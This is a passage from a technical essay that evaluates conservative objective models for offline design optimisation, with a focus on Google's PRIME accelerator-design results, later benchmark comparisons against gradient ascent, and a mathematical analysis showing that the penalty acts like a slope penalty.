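Gradient ascent suits inputs that can change by small amounts, but a chip's settings can take only certain values. A memory size halfway between two allowed values, for example, cannot be simulated. Latency also does not vary smoothly from one allowed value to the next. *DiffAxE* (Ghosh, Moitra and colleagues, 2025), a later study of accelerator design, describes its runtime data as "highly irregular and discontinuous".

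PRIME finds its negative examples with the firefly algorithm, an evolutionary search that needs only the network's predictions, not their gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs and treats those with lower predicted latency as brighter. In each round, every candidate moves part of the way towards the brighter ones, more strongly towards those nearby, and also changes a little at random. The population gradually gathers around designs that the current network predicts to be fast. Training raises the predicted latency of these designs, and the population moves on to others that now have lower predictions.

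The final search on the trained network uses the same algorithm, so the penalty acts on the kind of design that search will propose. But PRIME has no equivalent of the original method's limit of 50 steps from a data point. A population can end up anywhere among the 452 million combinations, and only the penalties and the network's generalisation discourage it from moving far from the records.

### Choosing α and β without a simulator

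The original work on conservative objective models used true scores from two of its benchmark tasks to study the method's settings. Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues choose PRIME's settings using only the recorded data. They withhold some of the best recorded designs from training, train networks with different values of α and β, and save copies of each network during training. They then keep the copy that ranks the withheld designs most accurately.

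They measure the ranking with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of designs that the network puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four designs make six pairs, so if the network gets five right, the correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one −1. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the prediction errors, which suits a surrogate whose predictions may all be too high by the same constant.

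Choosing settings by rank correlation on good designs fits the later finding of Tan and colleagues that squared error is a poor guide to final performance. Kumar and Geng say this kind of test works reasonably well as a heuristic, but they still count model selection among the field's most important open problems. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, validation data in design do not come from the same distribution as test data, because the search changes which inputs the network receives.

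PRIME's rule for choosing α is better at detecting too much caution than too little. The held-out designs are good, feasible and missing from the training set, so an excessive penalty would make the network wrongly predict that they are slow. If α is too large, the network will probably rank these designs poorly and the rule will reject that value. But the penalty is useful for bad designs that a search would otherwise choose, and the held-out set contains none. A network could therefore rank the held-out designs perfectly and still predict an impossibly low latency for a chip that nobody has simulated.

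### Nine chips for nine applications

Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues compared PRIME with three search methods that could query the simulator. Of the three, an evolutionary search did best on average. The first three columns of figures below give the latencies they report, in milliseconds. The last gives the latency of the fastest feasible design that Google Research lists in the released data.

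| Application | Best training design | Evolutionary search with the simulator | PRIME | Fastest in the released data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetEdge | 354.1 | 320.3 | 298.5 | 252.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 410.8 | 238.6 | 207.4 | 191.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 938.4 | 501.3 | 454.3 | 405.2 |
| M4 | 780.0 | 383.6 | 370.5 | 335.6 |
| M5 | 449.4 | 198.9 | 208.2 | 202.6 |
| M6 | 369.9 | 120.5 | 131.5 | 127.8 |
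| U-Net | 1,333.2 | 791.6 | 740.3 | 611.0 |
| t-RNN decoder | 890.2 | 770.9 | 132.9 | 128.1 |
| t-RNN encoder | 584.7 | 865.1 | 130.7 | 128.0 |

PRIME's designs were on average 2.46 times as fast as the best training design and 1.54 times as fast as the evolutionary search's designs. Both averages are geometric means of nine ratios.

PRIME's advantage over the training data is solid. It beat the best training design on all nine applications, and its designs were still about 1.96 times as fast on average when the two recurrent networks are excluded. Its advantage over the simulator-driven search comes almost entirely from those two networks, where its designs were 5.8 and 6.6 times as fast. On the other seven applications, they were only 1.04 times as fast on average. PRIME won on five of these and lost on M5 and M6, where its latencies were 5 and 9 per cent higher.

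An advantage of 4 per cent is still a good result for a method that never queried the simulator while searching. The large ratios on the recurrent networks may be due as much to poor searches as to PRIME. All three simulator-driven searches ended at nearly the same latencies, about 771 ms for the decoder and 865 ms for the encoder, which suggests that they got stuck in the same place. The best of PRIME's deliberately poor training designs already ran the encoder in 585 ms, so a search starting from that design would have begun with a better result than any of the three reached.

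The released data also support this. The feasible t-RNN designs have average latencies of 662 ms for the decoder and 731 ms for the encoder, so the average design was faster than the final designs from the searches. Some designs in the data may exceed the area limit, because area is recorded separately and the averages ignore it. The same caution applies to the last column of the table, where the fastest design beats PRIME's on every application, by 2 to 17 per cent. If many of the fastest designs did fit on the chip, PRIME came close to matching the designs the researchers had withheld from it, but did not surpass them.

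### One chip for several applications

A phone runs many networks on one accelerator, so a designer often wants a design that is a compromise between them. For this case, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues train a single surrogate on the records of several applications. The surrogate's input is a design and a context vector, a short list of numbers that describes the application, including its numbers of convolutional and feed-forward layers and its total number of parameters. They then search for the design with the lowest average predicted latency over the chosen applications.

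Across seven combinations of applications and area limits, PRIME's designs were on average about 1.2 times as fast as those of the best simulator-driven search. The advantage was again larger with recurrent networks, at between 32 and 41 per cent on the four combinations that included one or both of them, compared with between 1 and 8 per cent on the other three.

Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar examine the chip designed for all nine applications under a limit of 100 mm², where PRIME's advantage was a factor of 1.35. PRIME chose 64 cores and about 2 megabytes of memory in each processing element, while the simulator-driven search chose 128 cores and half as much memory. The extra memory helped the recurrent networks, which need a lot of it. Having fewer cores hurt M5, M6 and U-Net, which need a lot of arithmetic, and PRIME's chip was slower on those three applications but faster on the other six.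 Because every millisecond has equal weight in the average, a very large reduction in latency on two applications can outweigh losses on several others.

The context vector also lets the surrogate predict latencies for an application that was missing from its training data. A designer describes the new application and runs the search without simulating it. Across four such tests, PRIME's designs were 1.26 times as fast as those of a simulator-driven search that could simulate the new applications. The two methods performed about equally in two of the tests. In the other two, PRIME trained its surrogate on seven applications and designed chips for U-Net and the t-RNN decoder. Those chips were 1.44 times as fast under the 29 mm² limit and 1.66 times as fast under the 100 mm² limit.

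Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar note that PRIME's advantage on new applications grew with the number of training applications, as one would expect if the surrogate learns something general about chips. But the seven training applications in the larger tests included the t-RNN encoder, whose best designs have nearly the same latency as the decoder's. The surrogate had not been trained on the decoder, but it had been trained on the encoder, which shares the decoder's need for memory. A harder test would be to leave both out of training and then design a chip for one of them.

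### The saving in simulation

A search that relies on a simulator has to start again whenever the applications or the area limit change, but designers can reuse a log of old simulations for many design problems. Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues report that PRIME reduced total simulation time by 93 per cent when designing for one application and by 99 per cent when designing for several.

How much simulation time a company would save depends on whether it already has a log of past designs. Google's released data contain 500,000 to 1 million records per application, and someone had to run the simulator to find out which designs were feasible and which were slow. A team with years of records from earlier chips has already done this work. A team designing a new kind of chip would have to simulate at least the training designs, including the infeasible ones.

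The offline approach can also be combined with simulation. Kumar and Geng point out that one can always turn an offline method into an online one that does at least as well, by simulating its proposals, adding the results to the data and repeating. Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar suggest the same use for PRIME. PRIME's advantage was 4 per cent on seven of nine applications, so its most plausible role is to give a simulator-driven search a good starting point. This might also have helped the searches that stalled on the recurrent networks.

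### Did anyone build the chips?

Neither the paper nor the Google post reports building a chip that PRIME designed. The researchers scored the final designs in simulation, and Google Research describes the source of the data as an "industry-grade cycle-accurate simulator", which models the chip's work clock cycle by clock cycle. This is a stronger oracle than the learned models in some Design-Bench tasks, because the simulator's results don't depend on whether a design resembles earlier ones. Physical chips could still behave differently, for example because of heat or manufacturing faults.

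Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar also used simulation to compare PRIME's designs with the EdgeTPU, a Google accelerator that engineers designed by hand. The EdgeTPU's figures came from a simulator tuned to match the real hardware. With a chip area limit of 27 mm², PRIME's designs were 2.69 times as fast on average and reduced area by a factor of 1.5, although PRIME was not trained to reduce area. On the three MobileNet applications, for which engineers had mainly optimised the EdgeTPU, PRIME's designs were 1.85 times as fast.

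The t-RNN encoder again had the largest ratio, 11.84, and without the two recurrent networks the average falls from 2.69 to about 1.8. The comparison is also between nine specialised designs and one chip that has to serve every application. A chip designed for a single network should beat a general one on that network, so the 2.69 average reflects both specialisation and PRIME's search. The MobileNet result is the fairest of the nine, and its simulated improvement of 85 per cent is large.

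### How much did the penalty contribute?

PRIME changes several things at once, and comparing it with simulator-driven searches does not show how much each change contributes. Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to measure their effects. The variant most relevant to conservative objective models keeps the negative examples that the search finds but drops the infeasible designs, so its loss is the regression term plus the α term. This variant found a faster design than the plain surrogate on eight of the nine applications.

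If the penalty made no difference and each application were a coin toss, eight or more wins in nine would happen about 2 per cent of the time. But the nine results are not independent, because the three MobileNets are similar and the two halves of t-RNN behave almost identically. The ablation is still better evidence for the penalty than the comparison with plain gradient ascent on Design-Bench, where the two searches differed in length as well as in their surrogates.

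A separate table compares PRIME with a version that follows the original method and finds its negative examples by gradient ascent. On the three applications tested (MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and M6), PRIME found the fastest chips, the gradient-ascent version came second and the plain surrogate came last. So the penalty helped with either way of finding negative examples. It is unclear how much of PRIME's lead over the gradient-ascent version comes from the firefly algorithm, because the original method also has a data term and a gap limit that PRIME lacks.

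The values chosen for α weaken the case for the penalty. The paper lists the values of α and β that the held-out ranking test selected in 26 experimental settings, and α is 0 in 11 of them. PRIME took its use of the search's negative examples from conservative objective models, but when α is 0 those examples have no effect on training. The surrogate is then an ordinary regression model plus whatever the infeasible designs add.

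Those zeros may mean that the penalty was unnecessary, because the network had already learned from thousands of infeasible designs which designs to avoid. Or the ranking test may have rejected a useful penalty, because it measures the harm a penalty does to predictions for good designs but not the errors it prevents elsewhere. Simulating the designs that the search proposes at each value of α could distinguish these explanations. This is practical for a research group that has the simulator, even if the method itself must not use it.

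Some rows of the ablation also do not match the settings that the paper lists as chosen. With α = 0, for example, the variant that uses mined negatives but no infeasible designs has only the regression term in its loss, so it is identical to the plain surrogate and could beat it only by chance. This variant wins on eight of nine applications, so those runs must have used a positive α. The ablation shows that such a penalty can help on this problem, but the models it compares may not be the ones that produced the headline latencies.

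### Do the predictions stay on the safe side?

An appendix to the paper plots the predicted latency of designs found by the search against their simulated latency. Many of the designs found with the plain surrogate were much slower than predicted, which confirms that an optimiser exploits a surrogate's errors even when the design has only ten discrete settings.

For PRIME, all the plotted designs were faster in simulation than the surrogate predicted. This suggests that the conservative bound held for each design found, whereas the original theory does not claim this much even for an average. PRIME omits the data term, which probably helps to explain the result, since without that term it can raise its predicted latencies everywhere, including at the known designs.

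Such a bound may be of little help in choosing a chip, because a surrogate that predicted a latency of one hour for every design would satisfy it too. Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues recognise this, and argue that the search needs only the relative order of the predictions to be right. In an enlarged part of the plot, designs with lower predicted latencies also tended to have lower simulated latencies. This supports their argument, but the plot shows designs from PRIME's own search, which cover a narrow range. The useful comparison would be with a plain surrogate's ranking of the same designs.

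*Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ranking with a very different surrogate. It uses a language model to propose configurations for a neural processing unit, a type of accelerator, and screens them with a roofline model, a simple formula that estimates speed from a chip's arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth. The formula only has to judge whether a proposal is plausibly worse than the current best. Its ranking was only moderately accurate, but in two runs the screening avoided 24 and 46 simulator calls, about half of all proposals, without worsening the final design. The simulator still checked the remaining proposals, so ranking errors did less harm than they would in PRIME, where the surrogate makes the whole decision.

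### Accelerator design since PRIME

Google released PRIME's code and data in 2022, but no prominent accelerator design method from 2024 to 2026 appears to train its surrogate with the conservative penalty.

*AIRCHITECT v2* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict good designs for a given workload. To handle unevenly distributed training data, it uses contrastive learning, which teaches the network to represent similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Its designs for unseen workloads performed 1.7 times as well as those of competing methods. It changes how the network represents designs but does not limit how high its predictions can go.

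Ghosh and colleagues generate designs with a diffusion model instead of climbing a surrogate. They first train an autoencoder, which compresses each design into a short code and reconstructs it, together with a network that predicts performance from the code. Training the two together makes runtime vary smoothly across the codes. The diffusion model, which generates examples by removing noise step by step, then produces codes for a requested workload and performance. This resembles the generative methods that conservative objective models were meant to replace, in which designs stay realistic because a generator produces them. They report lower energy-delay products (energy multiplied by running time) than five earlier methods, with much shorter searches. The five do not include PRIME, so there is no direct comparison between the two approaches.

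*Beacon* (2026), which uses several language-model agents to design accelerators made of multiple smaller chips, also omits PRIME from the offline surrogate methods in its review of earlier work. It lists Mind Mappings, GANDSE, VAESA and two versions of AIRCHITECT, and argues that such methods are hard to apply when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, because they need large numbers of sampled designs. PRIME was meant to reduce that need by reusing failed designs and old records, but the records have to describe the same kind of chip, and a company may have none for a chip made of several different parts.

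## Do later comparisons by other groups agree?

Other groups confirm the 2021 result on the Ant task, where the penalty clearly helps, but they don't confirm that conservative objective models outperform the alternatives overall. The evidence comes from researchers who propose a new offline optimiser and run older ones as baselines. The 2022 Design-Bench paper isn't an independent check, because the same four people (Trabucco, Kumar, Geng and Levine) wrote both it and the paper that introduced the method. Trabucco also published the baseline code that other groups often run.

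Three comparisons from 2026 include both the conservative model and plain gradient ascent. The largest, *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), tests 24 methods on six tasks. It also proposes SPADE, a surrogate that lowers its predictions for designs far from the known ones. The two tasks that are new here are TF Bind 10, a ten-letter version of the DNA task, and a task that mixes text from five sources to train a language model, which has only 472 recorded mixtures.

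*End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) introduces D2C, which steers a generative model towards better designs, and compares it with 12 baselines on four Design-Bench tasks. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026), Fadhel, Tran and colleagues give each method only the worst-scoring 1 per cent of the usual training data, about 100 designs for each robot and 329 for TF Bind 8. They first train their own method, OptBias, on synthetic problems.

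| Comparison | Tasks | Methods | Runs | Baseline scores | Mean rank, conservative model | Mean rank, plain ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 6 | 24 | 8 | copied from an earlier paper where available, otherwise new runs | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* | 4 | 13 | 5 | new runs of public code | 6.75 | 10.38 |
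| Fadhel and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 4 | new runs on 1 per cent of the data | 6.08 | 5.17 |

The next table gives the best-of-128 scores. The figures after ± are standard errors in the SPADE comparison and the spread between runs in the other two.

| Comparison | Task | Best training design | Plain ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 ± 0.029 | 0.878 ± 0.031 |
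| SPADE | D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.860 ± 0.021 | 0.929 ± 0.016 |
| SPADE | Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.505 ± 0.013 | 0.481 ± 0.028 |
| SPADE | TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.923 ± 0.011 | 0.937 ± 0.025 |
| SPADE | TF Bind 10 | 0.511 | 0.732 ± 0.041 | 0.755 ± 0.017 |
| SPADE | Text mixture | 1.000 | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 0.815 ± 0.008 |
| D2C | Ant | 0.565 | 0.749 ± 0.034 | 0.863 ± 0.021 |
| D2C | D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.937 ± 0.014 | 0.935 ± 0.013 |
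| D2C | TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.854 ± 0.029 | 0.949 ± 0.018 |
| D2C | TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.575 ± 0.039 | 0.598 ± 0.034 |
| Small data | Ant | 0.123 | 0.734 ± 0.054 | 0.908 ± 0.042 |
| Small data | D'Kitty | 0.307 | 0.831 ± 0.034 | 0.705 ± 0.012 |
| Small data | TF Bind 8 | 0.124 | 0.782 ± 0.117 | 0.438 ± 0.000 |
| Small data | RNA 1 | 0.028 | 0.475 ± 0.134 | 0.279 ± 0.059 |
| Small data | RNA 2 | 0.027 | 0.497 ± 0.091 | 0.278 ± 0.120 |
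| Small data | RNA 3 | 0.066 | 0.317 ± 0.072 | 0.293 ± 0.044 |

### Where the penalty helps and where it hurts

The penalty improves the score on Ant in all three comparisons, by more than the runs vary. The size of the gain depends mostly on how badly plain ascent does, because the conservative model's score is steady, ranging from 0.863 to 0.944 across these comparisons and the 2021 result. Plain ascent scores 0.293 in 2021 and again in the SPADE comparison, but 0.749 and 0.734 in the other two, so the penalty's gain shrinks from 0.65 in 2021 to 0.11 in the D2C comparison.

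Fadhel and colleagues gave plain ascent less and worse data, which is unlikely to explain why it improved. The difference more likely comes from the set-up, such as how long the search ran, which designs it started from or how robots were scored. The repeated 0.293 may also be a single measurement copied between tables, since Yang and colleagues took baseline scores from an earlier paper when they could.

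On D'Kitty, the penalty helps in one comparison, makes no difference in another and hurts when the dataset is small. On the DNA tasks, it lowered the best score in 2021 but does not in the later comparisons. With the full training data, the conservative model scores higher on TF Bind 8 in both comparisons, though only the D2C margin is larger than the noise. On TF Bind 10, it scores 0.023 higher in both, which is at most about one standard error.

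The penalty does worst on small datasets. It hurts on four of the six small-data tasks, makes no clear difference on a fifth and helps only on Ant. This may be partly because of where Fadhel and colleagues start the search. They use the surrogate to pick promising starting designs from the rest of the dataset, with the scores hidden. The gradient ascent runs penalised in training may never have covered the regions around these designs.

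The text-mixture task is also small, and the conservative model's best proposal on it scores 0.815, although the dataset contains a mixture that scores 1.000. Excessive caution alone would not explain this, because a search that barely moved from the best known mixture would have scored close to 1.000. Unless the task's oracle gives different scores from those recorded in the dataset, the penalised surrogate must have led the search to worse mixtures.

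None of the three comparisons includes the Hopper controller task, which has 5,126 dimensions and is where the method did best in 2021. The five Design-Bench tasks that Qian and colleagues use also leave it out. The largest remaining Design-Bench input is Superconductor, with 86 dimensions, and the penalty's effect there is within the noise. The later work therefore provides no evidence for or against the claim that the penalty helps in very high dimensions.

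The D2C study compared the conservative model with plain gradient ascent on two engineering problems, with mixed results. The first was to shape a laser pulse, described by 256 numbers, to make a fusion fuel capsule release more neutrons. On randomly chosen pulses, the conservative model raised neutron yield by 3.14 per cent, against 2.31 for plain ascent, but on pulses that were already among the best it gained only 0.43 per cent, against 1.46. The second was to schedule a data centre's work over 144 ten-minute intervals to reduce carbon emissions. The conservative model cut emissions by 1.33 per cent, against 0.14 for plain ascent.

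These results provide little evidence about the penalty itself. Every surrogate-based baseline used the same frozen surrogate, so it is unclear what distinguished the two methods.

### What happens to the typical design

Yang and colleagues also report the median of the 128 proposals, and for these scores they ran all the baselines again.

| Task | Best training design | Plain ascent, median | Conservative model, median |
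|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.206 | 0.564 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.334 | 0.316 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.539 | 0.439 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.511 | 0.539 | 0.467 |
| Text mixture | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.801 |

On Ant, D'Kitty and TF Bind 8, the median score of conservative objective models is almost exactly the score of the best training design. The same may be true of TF Bind 10, since the D2C study lists 0.467 as the best training score for that task.

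This is probably not a coincidence. Design-Bench withholds the best designs, which leaves many others scoring just below the cutoff, so the 128 designs from which the search starts score nearly the same as the best remaining one. On TF Bind 8 the median is 0.439 with a standard error of 0.000 over eight runs, as expected if the search left the typical design unchanged or barely improved it. In the small-data comparison, the conservative model's best score on TF Bind 8 is also nearly constant, at 0.438 in every run, which is about the score of the best design in the full set that the starting points came from.

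The 2021 paper reported a median of 0.497 on TF Bind 8, so the typical design did improve in the original runs. But the new medians are consistent with a search that keeps true scores from falling on the robot tasks largely by staying near its starting points. On the DNA tasks, where plain ascent improved the typical design, the same behaviour lowers scores by about 0.07 to 0.10.

### Where the method stands now

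In the SPADE comparison of 24 methods, the conservative model comes 19th by mean rank on best-of-128 scores and 22nd on medians. Plain ascent ranks above it on both. Plain ascent's lead on best-of-128 scores comes from one task, the text mixture, where it ranks third and the conservative model ranks 20th. Without that task, the conservative model has the better average rank, about 14.6 against 16.2 for plain ascent.

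SPADE itself has the best mean rank, 2.8. ROOT, which learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones, is second at 5.0. BDI, which learns to predict scores from designs and designs from desired scores, is third at 5.7, and the ranking-based surrogate of Tan and colleagues is fourth at 6.2. All four rank far ahead of the conservative model.

The D2C comparison is more favorable, ranking the conservative model sixth of 13, behind D2C, two other methods built on generative models, a simple sweep over a generative model's settings, and CMA-ES.

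The SPADE and D2C comparisons share 11 baselines and four tasks (Ant, D'Kitty and the two DNA tasks), but their rankings of those baselines on those tasks barely agree, with a correlation of about 0.2. PGS, which learns a policy for steering gradient steps, ranks second in one and ninth in the other, while REINFORCE ranks last in one and fifth in the other.

The conservative model is an exception, with an average place among the 11 of 5.0 in both, against 7.5 and 8.6 for plain ascent. Overall, it reliably improves on plain ascent on these four tasks, ranks in the middle of the older methods, and trails the newest ones.

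Each of the three newest methods finishes first in its own paper's comparison, where it has an advantage. For example, Yang and colleagues tuned two of SPADE's weights separately for each task with an automatic search, but ran the baselines with their original settings.

### How far can one trust the benchmark?

The most obvious problem is noise. On Superconductor, 12 of the 24 methods in the SPADE comparison score between 0.499 and 0.515. That range is about one standard error for a typical method, but it covers sixth to 17th place. On TF Bind 8 in the D2C comparison, five of the 13 methods, including the conservative model, have the same mean score of 0.949. Ranking turns such small differences into whole places, so a gap of one or two in mean rank means little.

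The trained models used to score designs, called oracles, are a deeper problem. *Overconfident Oracles* (Barrett, 2025) examined 12 methods for designing biological sequences whose developers had scored them with such models. Oracles with different architectures ranked the methods differently, and so did oracles with the same architecture but a different random seed in training. The analysis suggests that the oracles generalise poorly to sequences unlike their training data, which are the sequences design methods tend to propose. Barrett suggests adding biophysical measures of whether a sequence is viable, and limiting how far from known data the oracle has to score sequences.

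Design-Bench no longer includes GFP and UTR, but Superconductor still uses a trained oracle, so Barrett's result is a further reason to discount the small differences on that task. The TF Bind 8 scores are more reliable because they are laboratory measurements, and they are the closest thing to a real-world test of conservative models. With the full training data, the conservative model's best proposal scores 0.937 or 0.949, compared with 0.439 for the best training design, but plain ascent also reaches 0.854 or more.

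*End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* reports problems with the robot tasks too, which had seemed safe because a physics simulator scores them. It describes simulator scoring as sensitive to software versions, with documented reliability problems, and replaces it with an evaluation "grounded in the released benchmark data". If the replacement estimates a robot's score from recorded robots, it may give a respectable score to a robot that would fall over. That would help explain why plain ascent does so much better on Ant in the paper's table, and it would make collapse harder to detect.

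Scales also differ between papers. TF Bind 10 records a binding energy, for which lower is better, and Yang and colleagues reverse the sign. The best training design scores 0.511 in their paper and 0.467 in the D2C table. The conservative model's best-of-128 scores are 0.755 and 0.598 respectively, a difference many times larger than its lead over plain ascent in either table. *Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (2025) standardises the Superconductor scores but puts the other tasks on a minimum-to-maximum scale, so its Superconductor results can't be compared directly with those in other papers.

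The tables give only the score at the end of each search, so a reader can't tell from a final score of 0.88 on Ant whether the search was still improving, had stopped moving or had passed its peak. Qian and colleagues point out that following a search step by step requires scoring every intermediate design, which takes a lot of computation on Design-Bench. They ran their own step-by-step tests on two mathematical functions that are quick to compute, with 5 to 20 variables.

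### Audits against real evaluations

Outside the benchmark, surrogates should be judged by how their top-scoring designs turn out when measured. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) describes a case from materials science in which an autonomous laboratory, guided by a model's stability rankings, reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

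Ma and Zhao's own audit uses three problems for which they know every true score. For two of them, they trained and tested small machine-learning models at 1,152 and 576 settings. The third is an existing table of 15,625 neural network architectures with measured accuracies. They fitted 432 surrogates, half of them only on designs from the worse-scoring half, to imitate Design-Bench. For each surrogate, they took the design with the best predicted score in a random pool and compared it with the true scores.

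R², the usual measure of fit, was a poor guide to the quality of the surrogate's picks. On the architecture problem with training data from the worse half, its rank correlation with the loss from trusting the surrogate was only 0.33. A direct audit did much better, with a correlation of 0.80 after 120 rounds. In each round, the surrogate chooses a design from a pool, and the auditor measures that design and one fresh random design, then records whether the random one is clearly better.

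Two linear surrogates built from the same recipe show why the audit has to check the designs a surrogate is used to pick. Each overpredicted about 25 per cent of random designs by more than the tolerance. When each was used to pick the design with the highest prediction from pools of 1,000, one never overpredicted the pick by that much, and the other always did. Similarly, a standard method for attaching a guaranteed minimum to each prediction worked on random designs but failed on up to 99 per cent of picks. Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper has a related weakness because it bounds only an average.

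Ma and Zhao tested another kind of deliberately pessimistic surrogate rather than conservative objective models. Theirs was a set of decision trees trained to predict a value that the true score should exceed 80 per cent of the time. On the first problem, the true scores met the minimum predicted by two such surrogates in almost every case. On the second, one of two surrogates built the same way was reliable, but the other's picks from pools of 100 scored below the predicted minimum 30 per cent of the time.

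This was a milder test than gradient ascent because every candidate was a valid design from a fixed list. Pessimistic training still didn't guarantee a trustworthy surrogate, and only measurements of the selected designs showed which of the two had failed.

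## Does the penalty correct the model or only flatten it?

On the robot tasks, true scores usually hold up better when training includes the conservative penalty. Two quite different mechanisms could explain this.

The penalty may correct the surrogate. During training, gradient ascent repeatedly finds designs that the surrogate wrongly scores highly, and the penalty lowers those predictions, while the regression term keeps predictions high near good measured designs. The remaining peaks would then lie where true scores are high, so a search could run for hundreds of steps and still end at a good design.

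The penalty may instead only flatten the surrogate. If it shrinks the correct slopes along with the wrong ones, gradient ascent moves less and stops close to the good designs where it started. True scores then stay high because the designs hardly change, and a longer search would still lead to bad designs.

An engineer could use the surrogate to choose between new designs if the penalty corrects it. If the penalty only flattens it, the only benefit is a shorter search, which plain gradient ascent can match with a smaller step and about a fiftieth of the training computation.

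### For short climbs, the penalty acts on slopes

Let g be the surrogate's gradient at a data point x(0). If the slope hardly changes along the climb, T steps of size η move the design by d ≈ ηTg, and the prediction rises by

f̂(x(T)) − f̂(x(0)) ≈ g · d ≈ ηT‖g‖²

Now hold the endpoint fixed, so that d stays the same while training changes the weights θ. The derivative of the penalty is then αd · ∇θg, or αηT g · ∇θg. The derivative of ‖g‖² is 2g · ∇θg, so the weights change exactly as they would if the loss contained the term

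(αηT/2) · mean‖∇f̂(x(0))‖²

The conservative term penalizes the surrogate's squared slope at the data points. If the code also differentiates through the gradient ascent steps, the penalty's coefficient doubles to αηT. The term doesn't use true scores, so it shrinks correct slopes as readily as wrong ones.

Trabucco and colleagues contrast their method with training a network to be smooth, an approach they expect to fail when the true score changes abruptly. For short climbs the two approaches are effectively the same, because the method's penalty is then approximately a penalty on squared input gradients, a standard way to make a network smooth.

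The published climbs may be too long for this approximation. The next term in the expansion of the gap is (ηT)² gᵀHg, where H is the matrix of the surrogate's second derivatives. It is negligible only if ηT times the curvature is well below 1. For Ant, ηT is about 19, so the curvature would have to be well below 0.05. When this term matters, the penalty also pushes the surrogate to bend downwards in the direction of the climb, which can create a peak.

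### A straight line that climbs too far

Suppose the data are two designs, x = 0 with score 0 and x = 1 with score 1. The true score equals x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that, so the best design is x = 1.5. The surrogate is a straight line with slope w, and ηT = 2.

Regression alone gives w = 1. With the penalty, the best line with slope w passes through the middle of the data at (0.5, 0.5) and misses each point by (1 − w)/2, so the regression term is (1 − w)²/8. With α = 0.25, the slope penalty is 0.25w². The sum is smallest where (1 − w)/4 = w/2, which gives w = 1/3.

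| Search from x = 1 | Slope | Ends at | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, ηT = 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| With the penalty, ηT = 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| With the penalty, ηT = 8 | 1/3 | 3.67 | 1.56 | −0.67 |
| Plain ascent, ηT = 2/3 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

When the search runs for as many steps as in training, the penalty turns a useless design into a good one, and the prediction is a lower bound on the true score. But a search four times as long goes past the peak and collapses, so the penalty only delays this failure. Gradient ascent without the penalty ends at exactly the same design when it uses a third of the step size.

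The data don't show that the score starts to fall at 1.5. If it had kept rising, training would have produced the same line, and the penalty would have reduced the result from 3 to 1.67.

The details of the loss change only how far the search moves. Without the ½ on the squared error, as in the 2021 pseudo-code, the slope is 1/2 and the search ends at x = 2, where the true score is 1. If gradients flow through the climb, the slope is 1/5 and the search ends at x = 1.4. If the gap limit sets α, the climb has length √(ηTτ) whenever the limit binds, however steep the true score is.

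### How a slope penalty can change the direction of the climb

When the surrogate is a straight line in one input, a slope penalty can only shorten the path that gradient ascent takes, but with several inputs it can also change the path's direction. That change is a real correction, even though the model has no curvature.

For a linear surrogate, the penalty multiplies the slope along each independent direction of variation in the data by

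v / (v + αηT)

where v is the variance of the data in that direction. In the straight-line example, v = 0.25 and αηT = 0.5, which gives 1/3 again. Statisticians know this as ridge regression. It leaves a slope nearly intact where the data vary a lot and almost removes it where they hardly vary.

Suppose a dataset describes robots by two limb lengths, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98. Most of the robots have two nearly equal limbs. The variance is 1.98 in the direction that lengthens both limbs together, but only 0.02 in the direction that lengthens one and shortens the other. Suppose regression gives a slope of 1 in the first direction and 3 in the second, where the data provide little information about the slope.

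Plain ascent with ηT = 2 moves the design by 2 towards longer limbs and by 6 towards unequal ones, which takes it far outside the data. With the penalty at αηT = 0.5, the movements are 1.6 and 0.23, so the search mostly lengthens the limbs and keeps them nearly equal. A smaller step could not do this, because it would only move the design less far in the same bad direction.

If valid designs form a thin sheet, the penalty removes the surrogate's slope perpendicular to the sheet. But the penalty depends on the spread of the data, not on the true score. If robots with unequal limbs were faster, it would suppress the slope toward them just as strongly. A deep network is not linear, so the formula is only a guide to how it behaves.

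### Where a curved surrogate puts its peak

A straight line has no peak, so it can't show the correction that matters most for long searches. Suppose instead that the surrogate is a parabola, b + wx + cx², fitted to the same two data points. Regression alone doesn't determine the curvature, since x, x² and 2x − x² all pass through both points.

The penalty settles the question. With α = 0.25, ηT = 2 and small ascent steps, training comes to rest at about

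f̂(x) = 0.25 + 0.93x − 0.42x²

which has its peak at x = 1.10. A search from x = 1 ends at 1.08 after the trained number of steps and at 1.10 after four times as many, with true scores of 1.08 and 1.10. It can run for any length of time without collapsing.

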